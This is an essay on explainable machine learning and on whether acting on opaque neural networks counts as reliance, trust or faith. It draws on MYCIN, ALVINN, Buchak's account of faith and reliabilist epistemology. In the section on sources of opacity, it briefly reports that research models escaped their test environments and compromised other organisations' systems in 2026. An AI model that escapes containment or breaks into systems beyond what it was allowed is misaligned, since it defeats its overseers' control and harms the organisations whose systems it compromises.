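# Trust, Faith and the Opacity of Neural Networks: The Case For and Against Explainable Machine Learning

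## What is the difference between an inspectable and an opaque decision system?

Explainable machine learning is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of learned models understandable to people. A model is a procedure that turns information about a case into an output, such as a diagnosis or a credit decision. Engineers can write the procedure as a set of rules or have a computer derive it from examples. The most capable systems today are learned from examples, and most of them are neural networks, which compute an answer from millions or billions of numbers that no person chose individually.

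An inspectable model is simple enough for a person to read the whole rule it uses to make decisions. A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow its steps from input to output or take them in as a whole. Philosophers disagree about whether acting on an opaque system's answer is justified reliance on a tool, trust, or something closer to faith. Computer scientists have a related dispute about whether explanations produced after the fact help. Both disputes assume that a person who can read a rule has something that the user of a network lacks, and this difference needs careful definition.

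### One loan decided two ways

Suppose a lender knows three things about an applicant. She earns $30,000 a year, half of it goes on existing debts, and she missed one payment in the past year. The lender's written policy might be:

1. Refuse anyone with more than two missed payments in the past year.
2. Refuse anyone whose debts take more than 45 percent of income.
3. Approve everyone else.

The lender refuses her under rule 2, and everything that affected the decision is written down. She can check the figure, dispute it, or work out how much debt she would have to pay off to get a different answer. She can also argue that 45 percent is a bad cutoff.

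A very small neural network could take the same facts as inputs: income in tens of thousands (3), the debt share as a fraction (0.5) and missed payments as a count (1). The network has two intermediate units. Each one multiplies every input by a number called a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the total. This cut-off is the nonlinearity, and without it the network would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

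- Unit A: 0.8 × income − 2.0 × debt share − 0.5 × missed payments − 0.4
- Unit B: 0.5 × income + 1.0 × debt share − 1.0 × missed payments − 1.5
- Score: 1.2 × A − 1.5 × B − 0.5, with approval for any score above zero

For this applicant, unit A outputs 0.5. Unit B's total is −0.5, so it outputs zero. The score is 0.1 and the lender approves the loan. Without her missed payment, unit A would output 1.0 and unit B would output 0.5. The score would fall to −0.05, and the lender would refuse the loan even though her record was better.

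This is hard to predict from the eleven numbers, since the negative weights on missed payments in both units might suggest that missed payments always count against an applicant. An extra $10,000 of income adds 0.96 to the score of the applicant with the missed payment but only 0.21 to the score of the one without it. The income weight of 0.8 in unit A therefore does not measure how much income matters, because its effect on the decision depends on every other number in the network and on the rest of the application.

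Nobody picked the 0.8 for a reason, either. Training starts from arbitrary weights, runs past loans through the network, compares each score with what the borrower did, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the weights together fit the records. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) explains that larger networks also store what they have learned in the strength of many connections at once, and no single location holds a given fact.

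A patient reader can still notice the odd behaviour of a network with eleven numbers by trying a few cases. This quickly gets harder as networks use more numbers.

### MYCIN and the demand for explanations

The best-known early attempt to put expert judgement into readable rules was MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its rules came from medical specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints one of them in both code and English. If an organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, the rule gives "strongly suggestive evidence", at a strength of 0.8, that it is Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which is how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions were definitely true.

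MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, the program gathered the rules that could conclude something about its identity, then searched for other rules that could establish whether their conditions were met. When no rule could supply a fact, it asked the physician. As it ran, it recorded its goals and rules in a tree, which the physician could navigate with two commands, WHY and HOW.

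In a sample consultation, the program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. The stain, shape and oxygen requirement are already known, and if the infection did not begin in hospital, Rule 37 gives evidence at 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again gives the reason one level up, which is that another rule uses the category to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction and shows what a conclusion was based on. For the conclusion that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 27. For the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

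These explanations were true of the computation almost by construction, because the text on the screen was a translation of the rule that the program was executing. This report uses "fidelity" for how far an explanation is true of what the model computes. The usual term is "faithfulness", but that is easier to confuse with faith, which the report also discusses. Fidelity was easy to achieve in MYCIN because its designers had built every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions, each with its own English template. The program could even explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by showing what had prevented the relevant rules from applying.

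According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project, MYCIN's designers wanted the system to be able to defend its advice from early on, but they developed the idea of a transparent system gradually.

Physicians, however, wanted systems to explain their decisions. For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians around 1980, asking them to rate fifteen possible capabilities of a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, at 1.42, while "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" scored −0.45. They concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

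That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The respondents were people who had signed up for a course on medical computing, plus the 41 percent who replied from a sample of Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors. Almost half of the 146 respondents had no computing experience. They said what they would demand of an imagined machine, which is weak evidence of what they would do with a real one and no evidence that explanations would improve their decisions. Teach and Shortliffe also recommended justifications that are "understandable and persuasive", but an explanation can be both and still be false.

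### What the rules left out

MYCIN's explanations had another kind of gap, which the Stanford group discovered when it tried to teach with them. William Clancey, a computer scientist on the project, built a tutoring program called GUIDON that presented MYCIN's rules to medical students, but the students learned surprisingly little from them. Clancey's 1983 analysis, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, traced the problem to knowledge that the people who wrote the rules had used but never written down.

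Clancey's central example is a rule about an antibiotic: if the patient is less than eight years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The rule is easy to read, but it leaves out the facts that justify it, which are that the drug deposits itself in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and that people do not want black teeth. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that when he joined the project in 1975, he knew what all the words in the rule meant but "couldn't understand why the rule was correct". The WHY command couldn't explain this, since it could only report where in the chain of rules a fact would be useful.

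The missing justification matters most when a case is unusual. Tetracycline will not kill a child but an infection might, so a doctor needs to know the reason for the rule to tell when to break it. Clancey gives another example, an outbreak of Coccidioides meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients had usually been exposed by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but this time freak winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of the outbreak, but MYCIN could not diagnose it using its rules.

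Some omissions were harder to spot because the rules looked purely medical. MYCIN's rule linking alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis included the condition that the patient be over 17. This condition relied on the social assumption that minors are not alcoholics, and it was there to keep the program from asking a pointless question. The program tried competing rules in the order people had typed them in, so a student who wanted to know why one possibility came up before another could get no medical answer. The certainty factors combined the strength of the evidence with a judgement about how important it was to consider a given diagnosis when choosing treatment. A reader who saw 0.8 could not separate the two, so even a rule base can contain numbers that it does not explain.

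Clancey did not conclude that every rule should carry its full justification. Justifications have no natural stopping point, and explaining the tetracycline rule soon requires the theory of chemical bonding. The physicians whose practice the rules described often could not say why the rules were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively, and MYCIN solved its ordinary problems well without this knowledge. A satisfying explanation can also be wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, but it remains a good way to remember a sound rule. In explainable machine learning, such an explanation is called plausible, meaning that people find it convincing whether or not it is true.

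A rule can be inspectable without being justified. Inspection gives people a definite claim to challenge, and in MYCIN's case the people who wrote the rules could answer the challenge. When Clancey and his colleagues rebuilt the rules into a better organised system, they spent many hours with those people finding out what particular clauses were for. Nobody can explain the purpose of learned weights in this way, because nobody wrote them.

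### A driving network and the grass verge

Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, ran into this difficulty on the road in 1991. He had built ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images using a few minutes of a person's driving as examples. It was tiny by current standards. Waibel's lecture slides, *ALVINN*, list 960 inputs, one for each point of a coarse image, and 3,994 weights. Pomerleau later told Scientific American that everything seemed to go well until the vehicle approached a bridge and suddenly swerved. He grabbed the wheel and avoided a crash.

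Pomerleau's network had no WHY command, so he had to investigate it by showing it different scenes and recording its responses. He also drew each unit's weights as a picture, with a light square for each point of the image where brightness excited the unit and a dark square where brightness inhibited it. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), includes such a diagram for a network trained on a multi-lane highway. The heavy weights are in the upper corners of the image. The centre and bottom, where one would expect the road to matter most, had little influence on the steering.

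The cause lay in the training drive, a stretch of less than two miles with grass on the left the whole way. The further left the vehicle drifted, the larger the patch of grass in the corner of the image, and the more the driver steered right. The size of the patch therefore predicted the correct steering angle very well, and training had fitted the weights to it. On a bridge, a concrete barrier replaces the grass, so this cue is missing.

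In the thesis, Pomerleau measures the effect using guardrails, which appear as a bright triangle in the same corner. On 32 test images with a guardrail, the network's average steering error was more than double its average over the full set of 180. Pomerleau writes that the network would have driven off the road and crashed if left alone on that stretch. On an ordinary image from the same highway, its output almost exactly matched the human driver's. No one could have told from good performance in familiar conditions whether the steering depended on the lane markings or the grass.

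Knowing that the network relied on grass also made it clear why an obvious fix failed. Engineers often add random speckle to training images to keep a network from relying on accidental details. Pomerleau tried this and the steering got worse. The speckle hid fine features such as lane markings but left the big patch of grass intact, so the steering depended even more on the grass. He then used noise that imitated changes that really occur along a road, and the results improved.

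A central claim of Pomerleau's thesis is that neural networks "are not just black boxes", and he argued that the main reason to understand them is to know where they will fail. His diagrams support this claim only in part. Some units were easy to interpret. One, for example, responded to a road on the left of the image and prompted a left turn. Another detected the left edge of the road but also had strong weights down the far right of the image, which he called puzzling. The purpose of others was unclear, and he had to measure their responses to roads in many positions. The network had a few thousand weights and a clear spatial layout, yet Pomerleau looked for the role of the grass only after the network had nearly steered him into a bridge.

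### Opaque to whom, and for what reason

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined epistemic opacity in a way that much of the later literature uses. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that matter to knowing whether its result holds. It is *essentially* opaque if a being of that person's kind could not know them all. Humphreys was thinking of scientific simulations, in which a computer carries out far more steps than anyone could check, but the definition applies readily to neural networks.

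On this account, opacity is relative to a person's situation. MYCIN was opaque to the patient and much less so to the doctor using it. Clancey had come to a similar view by 1993, when he wrote that a "glass box" is a relation between a design and the practices of a community, not a property of the design. Essential opacity is relative to human nature instead. Someone reading one weight a second would get through ALVINN in a little over an hour, but would need more than three thousand years for a network with a hundred billion weights. No human being could take in all of the larger network's weights, even though a person could read any one of them.

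Whether a system is transparent under this definition depends on which elements count as "relevant". If only the steps of the computation count, MYCIN is transparent to anyone with a printout of the rules and the record of a consultation. If the grounds for each step also count, MYCIN was opaque to Clancey in 1975, even though he had the printout. People who disagree about whether a model is transparent are sometimes disagreeing about which elements are relevant rather than about the model itself.

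Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguished three sources of opacity. One is deliberate secrecy, when a company or a state conceals how its system works. Another is lack of training, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and character of machine learning itself, because a procedure that fits many quantities at once does not proceed in steps that match human reasoning. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Disclosure or an independent audit deals with secrecy, and education deals with lack of training, but none of these removes the opacity that comes from scale.

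Someone refused a bank loan may face all three at once, and a decision not to publish is easily blamed on the mathematics. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* describes a current case of secrecy. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify any of this, because the evidence was inside the companies. Access to the records would have helped them, but better explanation techniques would not.

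The companies' own engineers are in the opposite position, with access to every weight and ample training. Yet *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Engineers could in principle list every multiplication behind a given output, but a person cannot assess such a list. ALVINN's steering, for example, could be correctly described as a sum of weights multiplied by the brightness of points in the image, but that description would have warned nobody. A driver who had been told, more crudely, that ALVINN steered by the grass would have slowed down before the bridge.

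MYCIN's users could see which facts a conclusion rested on, though often not why those facts were good evidence for it. ALVINN's users could see the network's arithmetic but did not know what the steering depended on until Pomerleau investigated. Not knowing what a decision depends on is the more serious problem for most purposes, because people cannot ask whether a cue is a good one until they know what it is.

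It is uncertain how often a network relies on a cue that someone could name. In ALVINN's case one word was enough, but some researchers told Scientific American they doubted this would hold in general, because phenomena such as the weather or the stock market may have no short description. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave the magazine a hypothetical medical example. A network trained on old mammograms, with a record of which women later developed cancer, could come to respond to features of healthy-looking tissue that medicine has never identified. Its predictions might be very accurate, but a woman would have to decide whether to have a preventive mastectomy when neither she nor her doctor knew what her risk factor was.

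## What separates reliance, trust and faith?

If the woman in Vedaldi's mammogram example has the operation because a network rated her risk as high, she is at least relying on the network. To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will work or is right. People rely on chairs, train timetables and one another's habits, with or without good reason. Most philosophers who write about trust and faith think that both involve more than reliance, but they disagree about what else is involved, and some of their accounts rule out trusting a machine.

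### Betrayal and disappointment

Much of the modern debate starts from the distinction between reliance and trust that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept late one morning, they could have felt disappointed but could hardly have accused him of betrayal, because they were relying on his routine and not on his goodwill. For Baier, trust depends on goodwill. A person who trusts someone accepts that they could harm her but does not expect them to.

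Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example is a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner.

Later philosophers often treat betrayal as the test of whether trust was present. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier wrote more cautiously that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down". Even being "let down" implies that somebody ought to have done better, and we can't say that of a chair.

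The idea that trust depends on goodwill has proved harder to defend than the distinction between trust and reliance. Onora O'Neill observed that a patient can trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch and someone else who eats the leftovers. The eater relies on the colleague but has no right to feel betrayed on a day without leftovers. If the two had arranged to eat together, the colleague would owe the eater an apology.

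On either version, people can trust only something that can have goodwill or make commitments. Karen Jones concluded in 1996 that people can rely on machinery, but "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She counted companies and government bodies as agents, and the word "artificial" leaves room for some machines. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system qualifies.

### Trusting a rope

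Climbers say that they trust their ropes, and they react with more than disappointment when a rope fails. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen takes them literally, and defines trusting something as relying on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. A walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it before each step, and she is glum if it gives way. On a firm path she thinks about something else, and if the ground gives way there, she is shocked and may well say that it betrayed her.

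Nguyen proposes that people use the unquestioning attitude to make outside things part of their own functioning. A rope that snaps is then more like a failing memory or a shaking hand, which people also describe as betraying them, than like a disloyal friend. Resenting the ground still seems silly, and Nguyen does not think that ropes or paths deserve moral blame. Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as another form of trust alongside the one that Baier and Jones describe.

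The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has suggested that anger at a failed device is really anger at its makers. Nguyen replies that a climber with an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, and knowing the manufacturer's intentions doesn't help. Machine learning adds another difficulty because the makers of a learned system may not understand it either.

Much of Nguyen's evidence comes from ordinary speech, including a trail-running manual and the recollections of earthquake survivors. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people also say that a car refuses to start without believing that it has a will. Still, the two ways of walking do differ, whatever we call them. A doctor who compares every output of a network with her own reading of the scan is relying on the network. If after some months she stops comparing and just acts on the output, she trusts it in Nguyen's sense,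 whether or not it was wise to stop.

Accounts of trust between people also say that trust conflicts with checking. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone lets another person drive the car home and then secretly follows the whole way. This looks like a failure to trust, whereas buying extra insurance before lending a teenager the car does not.

### Reliance that survives trouble

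Faith also seems to involve holding back from checking, and some writers use "faith" and "trust" interchangeably. In *How Does Trust Relate to Faith?*, McKaughan and Howard-Snyder distinguish them by what happens when things go badly. On their account, a person with faith in someone tends to rely on them, even when challenges arise, because of a positive stance toward their coming through. This stance includes something like belief and something like desire, neither of which has to be strong. They count Mother Teresa as an exemplar of faith without belief because she wrote of severe doubts about God's existence over several decades while continuing to live by her vow.

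They argue that trust does not need this resilience. Someone who asks a stranger for directions trusts the answer, but asks somebody else at the first sign that it was wrong. They also reject the idea that a readiness to feel betrayed is part of trust, and think it comes from a separate supposition that the other person has accepted, or should accept, being relied on. They conclude that faith is either a resilient kind of trust or a distinct state of mind.

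Fischer (2024), in *Faith, Trust, and Proportionate Resilience*, doubts that the example of the stranger shows that resilience separates faith from trust. A person following a stranger's directions usually keeps going even if a junction or two doesn't match the description. She has a little resilience because she has a little trust and not much is at stake. If resilience grows with trust in this way, it cannot mark the boundary between trust and faith, and faith may always include trust.

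McKaughan and Howard-Snyder are mainly concerned with faith in persons, although they say their theory extends easily to faith that a claim is true. If the theory were applied to a neural network, faith would be visible only after a setback. A doctor might be showing faith if she keeps following a network's advice just after it has made a bad mistake. On this account, her faith could still be reasonable if the mistake was unusual and the network's record is otherwise good.

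### Buchak's definition of faith

Lara Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, gives a more exact account, which connects faith directly to the decision whether to look at more evidence. Buchak defines faith relative to a claim, X, and an act, A. A person has faith that X, expressed by A, exactly when all of the following hold:

1. The person performs A.
2. Performing A "constitutes taking a risk on X".
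3. The person prefers "to commit to A before he examines additional evidence" over putting off the decision about A until he has examined it.

The definition of faith includes an act because people can have faith for one purpose and not for another. A driver may have faith that her car will start when she is going to work, but arrange a backup if she has to take a transplant organ to a hospital. Buchak allows that a disposition to act is enough if the occasion to act has not arisen.

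An act takes a risk on X if some alternative would be worse if X is true and better if X is false. Telling a friend a secret takes a risk on the claim that she will keep it. This clause excludes claims that make no difference to the person, such as a claim about which river is the longest in Egypt, and claims the person is certain of. People say "I have faith that you passed" to a friend who is waiting for an exam result, but not once they have seen the grade.

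The preference for committing before seeing further evidence distinguishes faith from other risk-taking. A husband who hires a private investigator to make sure of his wife's fidelity does not have faith in it, even if he is nearly sure what the investigator will find. An earlier version of Buchak's definition required the person to refrain from gathering further evidence, or to be someone who would refrain if there were any to gather. This was too strict, because a Christian who searches the historical record for evidence of the resurrection in order to persuade others can still have faith in it, as long as her own churchgoing does not depend on what she finds. The final version therefore allows a person to look for evidence, but not as a way of deciding whether to commit.

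On Buchak's account, a person can have faith in a claim while having exactly the confidence that the evidence supports. Buchak objects to the view that a person of faith acts as if the claim were certain, because such a person would stake a million dollars on it to win a penny.

Buchak illustrates this with Ann and Erin, who are each deciding whether to tell Dan a secret. They have the same evidence about him, the same 90 percent confidence that he will keep the secret, and the same amount to gain or lose. Either could first ask a third person what Dan is like. Ann tells him without asking, while Erin asks, hears that he is reliable, and then tells him. Only Ann shows faith, because Erin made her decision depend on what she heard.

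### What is it worth to look first?

Erin seems the more sensible of the two, and a theorem explains why. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at further evidence before deciding has a higher expected value than deciding at once, provided that looking takes no money, time or effort and that some possible finding would change the decision. Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. If only the first condition holds, looking and not looking have the same expected value. Someone who looks can still do what she would have done without looking, so looking cannot lower her expected value as she judges it beforehand. The theorem assumes that she can say in advance how likely each finding is and how much it should change her confidence, and that she will then choose the option with the highest expected value.

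The same reasoning applies to a doctor who has received advice from a network and could look at an explanation of it before acting. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the advice is right. Following it is worth 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and standard care is worth 8 either way. The explanation is an imperfect guide. It looks wrong in 60 percent of the cases where the advice is bad, and also in 10 percent of the cases where the advice is good. In 100 such cases she should expect these results:

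| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks wrong | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Explanation looks fine | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If she acts at once, following the advice is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 and standard care is worth 8, so she follows the advice.

If she looks first, what she does depends on what she sees:

- When the explanation looks fine, the advice is right in 81 cases out of 85. Following it is worth about 9.5, so she follows it.
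- When the explanation looks wrong, the advice is right in only 9 cases out of 15. Following it is worth 6, so she switches to standard care, worth 8.
- Over all 100 cases she gets 10 in each of the 81 cases where she follows good advice, nothing in the 4 where she follows bad advice, and 8 in each of the 15 where she switches. The total is 810 + 120 = 930, or 9.3 per case.

Looking first is therefore worth 0.3 more than acting at once, so it is worthwhile if the time and trouble it takes amount to less than 0.3. She benefits only in the 6 cases where the explanation exposes bad advice, saving 8 each time. She loses 2 in each of the 9 cases where a bad-looking explanation puts her off good advice.

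Now suppose that standard care is worth only 1, perhaps because the disease is dangerous and the usual treatment barely works. The values are then 10, 0 and 1, as in Buchak's standard example. Acting at once is still worth 9.0. When the explanation looks wrong, following the advice is still worth 6, far more than 1, so the doctor follows it whatever she sees. The explanation is as accurate as before, but it is now worth nothing to her because it can't change her choice. With these figures, it can do so only if standard care is worth between 6 and about 9.5.

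The value of an explanation thus depends both on the alternatives and on how well it separates good advice from bad. The error rates here are invented, and it would take empirical research to find out how informative real explanations are.

### When faith is rational

When standard care is worth 8 and looking has no drawback, a doctor who prefers to commit first is making a mistake by the usual standard of maximising expected value. If looking lowers expected value by more than 0.3, committing first is the better policy. Buchak concludes that faith can be rational mainly when looking would delay the decision. For example, an ambulance driver who has to choose a vehicle immediately should not stop to inspect the engine. Buchak also concludes that the case for faith is stronger when the person is already confident and when evidence against the claim would be inconclusive.

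The case where standard care is worth 1 is less clear. Looking gains the doctor nothing, so if it is also free, she has no reason to prefer either option. Whether she can rationally have faith then depends on whether the definition requires her to strictly prefer committing first or allows her to be indifferent, which Buchak leaves open. Buchak also thinks expected value is too narrow a standard of rationality. People who give extra weight to bad outcomes may sometimes reasonably decline even free evidence, because it could mislead them.

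In later work, *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority*, Buchak adds that a person with faith keeps to the commitment when evidence against the claim turns up, unless that evidence is definitive. This can be rational if the commitment, like a friendship or a long project, brings benefits that she would lose by backing out. It is harder to see what a doctor gains by sticking with a network despite contrary evidence, apart from the time she saves by not reconsidering.

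### Does opacity make reliance into faith?

On Buchak's definition, a person can rely on an opaque system without having faith in it. Opacity removes one kind of evidence, a view of the grounds for an answer. Faith is a stance toward evidence, and a person can take it toward any system, readable or not. A doctor who checks a network's record on similar patients, asks a colleague, and lets her decision depend on what she learns is in Erin's position. She doesn't have faith in the advice, although she has no idea how the network arrived at it. A physician in the 1970s who followed MYCIN's advice and preferred to commit to it without typing WHY would have had faith in a program whose rules anyone could print out.

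Ordinary usage seems to contradict this. People say someone acts on faith when no check is possible, without asking what the person would have done with more evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith* retells William James's story of a lost hiker who can get home only by jumping a wide crevice and thinks she has an even chance of making it. Her jump looks like a leap of faith, yet she has declined no evidence, because none was available.

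Buchak's final wording leaves the hiker's case unclear. If the hiker waited for more evidence, she would never jump, so anyone who jumps must prefer to commit first. On this reading, everyone who acts on a risky claim they cannot check has faith. Under the earlier wording, faith depends on what the person would do if evidence were available, so a hiker who would gladly have measured the gap does not have faith. This test fits the rest of Buchak's account better because it classifies people by their attitude rather than by whether they had the chance to check. However, it uses "faith" more narrowly than most people do.

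Users of opaque networks are rarely as badly off as the hiker, because they can usually check something. But they may be unable to check the reasons for a particular answer, which may be why people call such reliance faith.

An older tradition would call it faith for another reason. In this tradition, which Buchak traces through Augustine, John Locke and Elizabeth Anscombe, having faith in a claim means believing it on someone's word. A person could therefore have excellent evidence that a source is accurate and still have faith in what it tells her. This view applies to a network only if a network is the kind of thing whose word a person can take.

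*Faith and Epistemology* (2018) goes further and denies that faith has to involve risk or go beyond the evidence. In one of its examples, a visitor to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-floored bridge with a long safety record, knows that the bridge is safe but is terrified. She puts faith in it by walking out anyway. In another, an officer on a stricken spaceship has to fit thirteen groups of six into an escape pod that holds 80. She works out that there are 78 people and sends them in without checking her sum. Her evidence guarantees that they will fit, but acting on her own arithmetic under that pressure takes faith. On this account, faith is reliance on a judgement or method despite an apparent weakness in it, whether or not that weakness is real.

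Defenders of Buchak could reply that the visitor is overcoming fear, which takes courage rather than faith. The disagreement is partly about what "faith" means, as *Faith and Epistemology* half concedes. It proposes that a speaker is right to call something faith when the conversation treats doubt as natural for a person in that position. A patient who worries about reasoning that nobody can see might then correctly say that her doctor followed the network on faith, while the doctor's colleagues, who know the network's record and think the worry is unfounded, might correctly say that the doctor did not. Neither description would settle whether the doctor was justified.

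## Does an oracle whose reasons cannot be checked demand faith?

An oracle is a source that gives answers without reasons the asker can check. A doctor who follows an opaque network's advice is consulting an oracle, and she may be wrong to follow it whether or not her attitude counts as faith. Cerutti, Grassi and Vallati (2018), in *Unveiling the oracle*, warned of a new religion in which people serve their computers and treat them as "mystic oracles" that they have to believe. They worried about biases that programmers and data scientists put into machines and that the machines cannot reveal. They proposed a machine that records every step behind a conclusion and can argue about it with people. MYCIN came close to this, but a complete record of a neural network's arithmetic would give people very little to argue about.

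The worry behind the religious comparison fits into a short argument:

1. Relying on an answer is justified only if the person can check the reasons for it, or if a responsible agent vouches for it.
2. An opaque network gives no reasons that anyone can check, and no responsible agent can vouch for its answers.
3. Relying on an opaque network's answers is therefore blind.

"Blind" here means unjustified. This is close to what people usually mean by acting on faith, though not to Buchak's definition.

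### Trust between scientists

The first premise matches a good deal of scientific practice, though it may sound too strict. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) starts from the fact that large research projects often have no member who could check the whole result. A biologist who cannot check a colleague's statistics has to trust him not to fabricate data or cut corners, and has to trust his value judgements, such as whether a false alarm is worse than a missed case. This is trust in a demanding sense, because a colleague who commits fraud betrays the people who relied on him. Scientists reduce their need for such trust through training, peer review and records that others can inspect later, but these safeguards also depend on trust, since somebody has to trust the reviewers.

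This account of trust covers instruments as long as someone understands them. People who cross a bridge are trusting its engineers and builders, and a scientist who uses a microscope she doesn't understand is trusting its designers. Koskinen argues that the account doesn't cover opaque neural networks, because they are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Even their developers cannot fully understand them, and nobody can take informed responsibility for the value judgements built into their classifications.

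Koskinen's example of what can go wrong is a small printed patch that looks to people like a psychedelic jumble of colours. Tom Brown and colleagues designed it in 2018 to fool image classifiers, which label almost any photograph containing it as a toaster. It is not entirely clear why the patch works.

Koskinen rejects the proposal to solve this problem by treating the scientist and the network as a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. Some philosophers who accept extended agents require the human part to monitor the instrument, which nobody can do with an essentially opaque network. Andy Clark drops this requirement, but then the scientist is answering for work she cannot oversee, and her colleagues have no good reason to accept that.

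Koskinen's conclusion is narrower than the argument above. She calls opaque networks extremely useful, but says philosophers have no theory that fits both their use and the role of trust in science. Ning Fan goes further in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) and claims that opacity makes it inappropriate to trust a system.

People can trust something that isn't trustworthy, because trust is an attitude they hold and trustworthiness is a property of the thing they trust. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, but she was not trustworthy.

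### Is a good record enough?

Alemi vouched for every diagnosis she gave her patients, but her word was poor evidence. A doctor's word is good evidence mainly because properly trained doctors are usually right. If so, a network that is usually right may not need anyone to vouch for its reasoning.

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can examine that process. Most people have no idea how they recognise a friend's face, but they are justified in believing that the friend is there. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied the view to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. On their account, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman.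 A reliable espresso machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, while a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

For a plain reliabilist, it is enough that the process is in fact reliable, even if nobody has any reason to think so. That is not much help to a doctor who is trying to find out whether her network is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore also ask for reasons to believe that a process is reliable, and they name four sources of such reasons:

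- **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. One team compared an epidemic simulation that represented individual Italians with another that divided the population into map cells linked by travel.
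- **History.** Methods that have worked tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that have failed.
- **Expert knowledge.** This is the weakest source, because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic.

Each source has to be reliable in turn. For example, if a simulation of housing segregation starts from random numbers that are not really random, its results are worthless, however carefully the researchers checked everything else. Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

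*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types: technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and knowledge, and scrutiny by other researchers and the public. A 2016 case shows why technical performance is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they shuffled the labels and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

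Durán argues that Wu and Zhang were still not justified in believing that anyone was a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and their network had no connection to any knowledge of these. The difference it found may also have been unrelated to criminality, just as ALVINN's steering depended on grass.

This example makes computational reliabilism more plausible but also less radical. The evidence that Durán asks for includes scientific theory, expert judgement and open debate, all of which come from responsible people. Durán has not shown that a doctor can rely on a network without people who vouch for it. But these people can vouch for the evidence that the network works without following its reasoning.

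Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, reaches a similar position by dividing trust into kinds. Some kinds plausibly require an explanation. If I trust someone to feed my cat out of goodwill, I need to understand why she does it. Baron thinks it is a mistake to trust current AI systems this way, because they have no goodwill or moral commitments. The kinds of trust that suit them, such as Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, do not require an explanation. In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme the Philosopher's Zone, Baron imagined finding an alien device in a field that is very good at suggesting recipes. Nobody could explain it, even in principle, but it would be reasonable to rely on it after it had suggested enough good recipes.

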